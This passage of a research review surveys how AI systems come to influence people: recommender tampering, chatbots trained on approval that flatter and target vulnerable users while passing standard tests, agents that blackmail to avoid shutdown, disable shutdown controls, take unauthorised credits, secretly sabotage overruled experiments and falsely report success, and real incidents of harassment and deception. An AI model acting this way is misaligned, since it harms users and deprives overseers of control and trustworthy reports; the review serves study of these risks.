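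The fix works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the model learned from people whom earlier posts had agitated, it would predict many clicks on inflammatory posts, which would bring back the incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the system won't change people's opinions. If a calm user would click on 32 of every 100 inflammatory posts instead of 20, the system would show inflammatory posts because the original user prefers them, and the user would become agitated as a side effect. The fix is also unattractive to a firm that sells advertising, because the firm would get 30 real clicks per 100 posts instead of 50.

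Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that people's interests also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Someone who takes up politics of their own accord would get few political posts from a system that relied on an old model of their interests. To update the model safely, designers would need to separate changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans think nobody yet knows how to do this well enough.

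### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender influences people's preferences because doing so increases their later engagement. The system doesn't need to represent opinions to do this. It may record only clicks and learn by trial and error that certain sequences of posts lead to more of them.

They tested this in a small simulation. A recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users started with a set chance of clicking on articles from each source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, at first clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75% of the time.

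The recommender learned to polarise every user except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. After that, it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on more often than before.

A rough calculation shows why the detour can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-winger's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. The recommender loses an average of 0.3 clicks on each of the eight, or 2.4 in all. It then gains an extra 0.35 clicks on each left-wing article, so it is ahead after seven of them. In a session of ten articles, only two would remain after the detour, and the recommender would lose clicks overall. Session length mattered in a similar way for Oberman's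 adviser, which made people reliant on it only when sessions were long enough.

The simulation shows that the best strategy can include tampering, even though the score counts only clicks. It doesn't show that commercial recommenders do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing research that found heavy exposure to opposing views can entrench people's own, and they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. They also chose a learning method guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually in a problem this small. A real platform has millions of users and articles, and its system might learn a strategy that works well enough without tampering.

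### Which preferences should count?

Giving the system a better goal than clicks, such as satisfying what people actually want, isn't enough if the system can also change what they want, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of nagging her, because soothing works better. Alice would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

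To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision processes that Turner and colleagues used. They replace the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The same event can therefore get a high reward under one state of mind and a low reward under another. Each action can change both the world and θ.

Suppose a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would give each exposure −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would give each further exposure +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the system's score at each step comes from Bob as he is at that step, then exposing him H times earns

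−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2),

which is positive once H is at least 3. The system converts Bob, at the price of one bad review.

Judging the system by the original Bob's preferences instead can also seem wrong. Suppose the system is a piano teacher, and Bob hates the first lesson but loves all the later ones. The numbers could be exactly the same, yet many people would think the teacher did him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not settle which version of a person has authority.

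Always favoring a person's original preferences also causes problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system has an incentive to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet, though he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

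They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement sets the score, and find that each has a serious flaw.

| Whose judgement sets the score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | People can't change their minds, or pay dearly for an old ambition |
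| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve beyond that, and may still push them |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | The system can often do nothing useful |
| The person now, with no thought for later | The system may use tricks whose costs come later |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from it |
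| Every possible version, all of whom must prefer the result to having no system | Often, only doing nothing passes |

Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, but it may well choose clickbait, because a misleading headline gets a click today and the system doesn't factor in the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

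None of the eight scores directly measures whether the system changed Bob's mind by persuasion or manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think an acceptable compromise may still be possible, since people help each other without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

A chatbot writes its own replies, so it has many more ways to affect someone than a recommender system, which chooses among things that other people wrote. Chatbot companies also have good reasons to train on their users' ratings. Ratings are free to collect and can help a system adapt to each person, and satisfied users come back.

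In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what such training might teach. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, Williams and colleagues trained the model towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then used the updated model in the next round. They wrote four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

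| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | Claim that the booking worked, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
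| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The good time they had if they tried it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Nearly all of these behaviours were rare or absent before training and appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one model more than three times as large.

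Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the model had an instrumental control incentive on the user in the booking and advice conversations. It got approval in the first by giving the user a false belief and in the second by changing what the user did. The political conversations were different because the simulated user already held the opinion and liked hearing it back. Flattery like this may also change people by making them surer of themselves, but the model got its approval whether or not they changed.

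### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-style users into two groups. One group gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged something harmful, and the other preferred responsible advice. Each user had a short background, which hinted that people in the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that people in the second made up their own minds.

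Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues showed this with two users who differed only in the description of their character.

A model can gain approval by giving harmful replies to a small minority of users, even if such replies would lose approval across all users. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else, and that 2 out of 100 users are vulnerable. A model that gives harmful replies to everyone loses 96 points overall. A model that gives them to nobody scores zero, and one that gives them only to the two vulnerable users gains 2 points. Targeting vulnerable users earns the most approval however few of them there are, as long as the model can tell who they are.

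That proviso is demanding. The model gains only if it wrongly treats fewer than about 2% of the other 98 users as vulnerable. At 5%, it would lose 4.9 points, more than it gained. The backgrounds in the experiment made it easy to tell the groups apart. Williams and colleagues got the same result when the text no longer called the vulnerable users gullible, but the model could still find some difference between the groups. Nobody knows how reliably a real chatbot could spot people who would reward bad advice, though a long chat history or a memory of past conversations would presumably help.

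Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and often found little or no change. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same as the original model. The tests consist of general questions, with nothing to suggest that the person asking is someone the model has learned to exploit.

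### How the attempted fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was going away.

The other approach was to have a second language model read the conversations and throw out any in which the chatbot behaved badly. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one with a list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Another version trained the chatbot against the bad conversations instead of removing them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and in most of the settings the filter had to throw out a large share of the conversations.

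In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination. The filter missed this because it looked like ordinary conversation. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed the overt cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

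Williams and colleagues also had some models write out their reasoning before answering. These models nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user to that end. The researchers are cautious about treating this as evidence of a plan, because a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it arrived at its answer.

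The experiment is good evidence of what a model can learn from approval when some people reward bad behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often real people reward it, because the researchers decided what their simulated users would like. They concede that the advice conversations in particular were unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, in which manipulation should in theory earn more reward, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on short conversations did. The models were small even for 2024, and companies don't normally train on thumbs-up ratings alone.

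### Competing for sales, votes and attention

A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether competition could have a similar effect. Their models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real American candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each one, a panel of 20 simulated people chose between two versions, and the model trained on the version most of them preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the panel's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful throughout, and used another language model to check for false or harmful content.

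The table gives the results for the variant with comments. A model evenly matched with the untrained version would win half of their contests, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in contests won | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
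| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78. Harmful content, which included false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, increased in nine out of ten comparisons.

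The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the last row. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

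Lying also explains little of the improvement in sales. The trained Llama model made false claims in about 0.3% more of its pitches. Even if each of those extra pitches won a contest the model would otherwise have lost, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the checker missed many false claims. On social media, the same model won more contests while making fewer false claims. So competition for an audience can encourage dishonesty, but a model can win more often without becoming more dishonest.

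The panel saw only the messages, so it couldn't catch invented details. Real customers would find out that the watch case wasn't silicone, and some would return the watch. El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the persuasive skill carries over from simulated to human readers. But nobody spent any money, and El and Zou didn't test the election statements or the social media posts on real people.

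### The update that OpenAI withdrew

By then, something similar had happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI reported in early May that the update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and several other changes, each of which had looked helpful by itself, had together weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. None of the tests it used to decide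 on a release measured flattery.

The episode supports Williams and colleagues' warning, made about six months earlier, that real users' approval can push a model towards telling people what they want to hear, and that a developer's usual tests can miss it. It doesn't support their more disturbing warning, that a model can learn to pick out vulnerable users or deceive people to get better ratings. OpenAI described a model that flattered people in general, and published no evidence that it had done either. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

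But flattery can do harm. In experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair their relationship with the other person.

### What real users approve of

The incentive in Williams and colleagues' simulation depends on people rewarding replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked for Anthropic, looked for this in real conversations with the company's model, Claude. They used language models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private chats.

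Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation could leave people less in charge of their own lives. A chatbot can encourage false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the user's neighbours are spying on them. It can take over moral judgements, such as whether a boyfriend is a bad person. It can also take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing every message that someone sends to a partner. The researchers call this *disempowerment potential* because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript whether any harm followed.

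Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought. Users typically asked for this, often repeatedly.

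Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training a model on these ratings alone would reward it for such conversations.

Ratings were lower in some of the conversations where the transcript showed that the potential had become real. They were well below average when people had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. Some people had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them and immediately regretted it. One summary of these conversations includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". But ratings stayed above average when people had come to believe something false and acted on it.

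Part of this contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases. They often recognised harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They recognised false beliefs by signs that the user had adopted them, and people are usually grateful for help in reaching a belief they hold. The contrast still matters for training, because ratings can correct a chatbot only when users notice that something has gone wrong.

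These ratings don't show that Claude learned to influence anyone. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers a whole conversation, not one reply. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

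Sharma and colleagues did test one link between approval and training. Developers often train a *preference model*, which learns from examples which of two replies is better and then scores the chatbot's replies during training. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so it didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't select against disempowering replies either. The conversations were artificial, and the language model that classified the replies was inconsistent.

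A developer could ask for ratings later, once people have seen how the advice turned out. This would catch more of the regretted messages, since many people who regret one probably never return to say so. It would help much less with false beliefs, because most of the people who had acted on them still held them. A system trained on late ratings would be judged by the user's views at the end, as in Carroll and colleagues' second option, and would have an incentive to make the false belief last.

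## Do AI agents put pressure on people when it would help their task?

The chatbots that learned to flatter and mislead did so because they were scored on users' approval. An AI *agent* is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email and a command line. It can have a different reason to influence people, because it may need someone's permission or signature to finish the task. If that person is reluctant, the agent has an incentive to pressure them, but Thorstad's distinction between useful and pursued goals implies that it won't necessarily do so. Researchers have to observe agents at work to learn how often they apply pressure.

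### Shortcuts in an office without people

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten language models seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do. In one, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale services back, request an extension and record what it decided. It can also find a shortcut, a tool that moves credits from another team's budget. Such transfers normally need the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account that the agent wasn't assigned, or to disable the controls that would shut down a training run. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. A program checks the state of the files and services afterwards, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

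Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were responsible for 57 of the 86, about 17% of their runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did.

The versions changed one thing at a time, with 210 runs of each.

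| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 1.9% |
| The same, but with monitoring | 2.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with an existential threat added | 1.4% |
| Rules on the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted, but useless for the task | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 17.6% |

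The 5.1% includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't quite a rate of disobedience. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the honest route was open, agents used the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Telling them that a lot depended on success made no difference. Whether the shortcut helped with the task mattered much more. Agents nearly stopped using a permitted shortcut when it no longer helped, and used a forbidden one about nine times as often when nothing else would work.

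None of these shortcuts acts directly on a person or tries to change anyone's mind, and the tasks had no live users to persuade or threaten. Moving another team's credits does harm that team, and disabling a shutdown control weakens people's ability to stop the agent. The agents came closest to influencing people in some of their final reports. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", and two models reported an analysis as submitted when the official submission had not gone through. A manager who believed such a report would have no reason to investigate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat these false statements as proof of deliberate deception, and an agent could instead have lost track of what it had done.

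In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed one AI agent to get another to approve a request that deserved rejection. Every model they tested increased approvals. Deception was the most effective tactic and coercion the least. Because the agents were instructed to exert influence, this is evidence that they can do so, not that they would without being told. The same tactics may also not work on human reviewers.

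### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which pressuring a person was the most obvious way for an AI agent to achieve its goal. The agent handled email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the agent down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Many models then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

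The researchers wrote the story so that the agent had few other ways to save itself, so little can be inferred from these figures about ordinary office work. The comparisons between versions of the story are more informative. In some versions the agent faced replacement, and in others it had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Either condition alone could be enough to produce blackmail, and blackmail almost disappeared when neither was present. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

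Models blackmailed less often when they were to be replaced by an equally capable model with the same goal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still did it in a majority of runs. An agent that only wants its goal achieved has little reason to resist such a replacement, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the models were simply choosing blackmail as a means to their goals.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer a different explanation for Anthropic's own models. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When it faced an ethical dilemma as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from the text it first trained on, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in science fiction might. In a related test where the agent could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly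 more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

If stories were causing the misbehaviour, training on better stories should reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour fell when they trained models on fiction about AIs that behave well, though none of it was written to be about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

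Training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehavior much more when the examples included ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

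According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 were both trained on scenarios structured much like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A model can therefore pass the blackmail test without being much more trustworthy in other situations.

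### Newer simulations

Because the old test had become less informative, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulations with 14 models from six companies. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it made the procedure do nothing, then posted a summary describing a routine success, and confessed only when the project lead asked pointed questions. The 11 other models in this scenario interfered secretly once in 220 runs, but they often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

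In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to send investors notices of how much money they will get back, using a figure that hides a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out the payment. In another, it warned investors not to rely on the figure, without telling the founder. A count of how often agents influence people without permission would include the truthful warning but not the agent's help in manipulating investors.

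Lynch and colleagues warn against using their failure rates to rank models. They searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the research scenario against particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a low rate might have failed as often as the others in a scenario adjusted to its own weaknesses.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The first well-documented case outside a simulation began in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code. The project required every contribution to involve a human who understood it, so Shambaugh closed the proposal.

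The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. According to Shambaugh's first account, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. Shambaugh didn't give way, and the agent later apologised.

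MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up an agent on their own computer and leave it running. The agent's anonymous operator came forward some days later. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a later post in Shambaugh's series, quotes the operator's explanation at length. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the criticism began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", but kept it running for six days after the attack.

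The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included praise for free speech. It also included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared, so the combative instructions may have come from the operator, the agent, or both.

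Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an AI. Activity records support his low estimate for a human pretender. According to The Shamblog, the agent worked around the clock for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The records are weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who could have given one in a short message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent, but noted that someone could easily prompt an agent to do such a thing on purpose.

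The purpose of the attack is also unclear. Shambaugh saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and the agent's comment in the discussion supports this. But the agent also had standing instructions to blog about its work, and the rejection was the most eventful part of its day. It could have written the post partly for that reason, without expecting to change his decision.

### Fake identities in a cyber test

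The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has better records of a more serious case. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it was testing whether seven models could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the usual safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

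In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used one to vouch for the code, which put pressure on a real maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

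Even if the maintainer had given in, it is very unlikely that this would have helped the agent with its task. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison excerpts, the agent appears to have picked the project because it mistakenly believed it was related to the challenge. An agent acts on the incentive it thinks it has, so a confused agent may pressure people who have nothing it needs.

The ten runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long campaign, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The rate of 10 in 122 is therefore a poor guide to how often a new agent would start similar misbehavior.

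### Why did they do it?

AISI thinks the agents were basically trying to complete their task. The office experiments are the best evidence that agents reason this way, because most of the shortcuts they took there were useful. A review done largely by other AI models found that 83 of the 86 cases were real attempts to advance the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. But this evidence concerns budgets and shutdown controls, and no one has run the same comparison with a person as the obstacle.

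Imitation explains some things that means-end reasoning doesn't, such as the effect of the AI's name and blackmail by a model whose successor would share its goal. It could also explain the tone of MJ Rathbun's post, since the internet has many angry essays by programmers whose work was rejected. The training results are less decisive than they look, because stories about admirable AIs would reduce misbehaviour whether they gave the model a better character to imitate or taught it better values. Imitation and means-end reasoning can also work together, since characters in stories usually blackmail people to get something.

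Operators' instructions matter too. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the three tasks with the most shortcuts on the two Gemini models, with the honest route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, a specific statement of the rule, and an official way to report being stuck. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed their safety training made this unnecessary. In the matplotlib case, the instructions encouraged stubbornness, though the published file contained no instruction to attack anyone.

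A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may decide that the people aren't real and that threatening them does no harm. In a version of the 2025 experiments that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. In the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work slightly more often when it mentioned a possible test (7 of 12 runs) than when it didn't (4 of 8), but the difference is far too small to mean much. Models mentioned a possible test in only 11 of the 1,680 office runs, though they may suspect one without writing it down. AISI still doesn't know when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

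Finally, some of the tests were badly built. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its intended limits. This probably made the misbehavior worse, but it can't fully explain it, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Outside tests, agents also face tasks they can't complete honestly. Once Shambaugh had closed MJ Rathbun's request, for example, the agent's only honest option was to leave the code alone and work on something else.

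An experiment could separate these causes. An agent would need a code change accepted, a study volunteer would play the maintainer, and the experimenters would change one feature at a time.

| If the cause is | The agent should apply less pressure when |
|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | the maintainer no longer has any say in whether the code goes in |
| Imitation | the situation looks less like a story about a wronged machine, but pressure would help as much as before |
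| Instructions | the operator deletes lines such as "Don't stand down" |
| Belief that the people aren't real | the agent gets convincing evidence that they are |
| A badly built test | an honest solution exists and the agent knows about it |

The first comparison matters most for the convergence thesis, which predicts that agents with many different tasks would all put less pressure on people once it stopped being useful. An agent that kept harassing a maintainer who could no longer affect its task would be dangerous for a reason other than the one the thesis describes.

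### How often agents simply did the work

In the office experiments, agents had little need of the shortcut when the honest route was open. Of the valid runs in that condition, they completed the task in 98.9% and did so by the honest route in 95.7%. Even when the honest route was blocked, they left the shortcut alone in 173 of 210 runs, and usually failed the task as a result. In one of these runs, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the decision to the finance department. Facing the same shortfall, an open model called GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and wrote that finance could sort it out later. In AISI's tests, agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs.

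The matplotlib case doesn't show how common such attacks are. Maintainers often close requests from agents, and nobody has counted how many agents simply moved on. Even a very low rate could affect a fair number of people. If maintainers rejected 100,000 contributions from agents each month and one rejection in 10,000 provoked an attack, there would be ten attacks a month. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents work and had removed much of his personal information from the internet. He thinks the same attack would work today against the right person.

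## What changes when AI makes influence cheaper and human labour less necessary?

An actor has a reason to influence people when the benefit exceeds the cost, and AI could change both. If a program can argue with voters or customers very cheaply, some attempts that used to lose money will become profitable. But if machines can also do people's jobs and fight wars, people's help will be worth less to an employer or a ruler. People could still vote, own land, protest and commit sabotage, so an actor with little need for their help could still want to keep them from interfering.

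### How well AI persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy out of 100 before and after the conversation. Under average conditions, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

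A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could, and it also beat models told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the factual claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

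Opinions about candidates may be harder to shift than opinions about policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 American presidential race in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people to test whether AI persuades better than a skilled person.

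| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14, depending on the experiment |

The researchers tried to give the 56 debaters, who included four world champions, every advantage. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but the coaching brought no statistically significant improvement.

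The AI's advantage came from its speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When held to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

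Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

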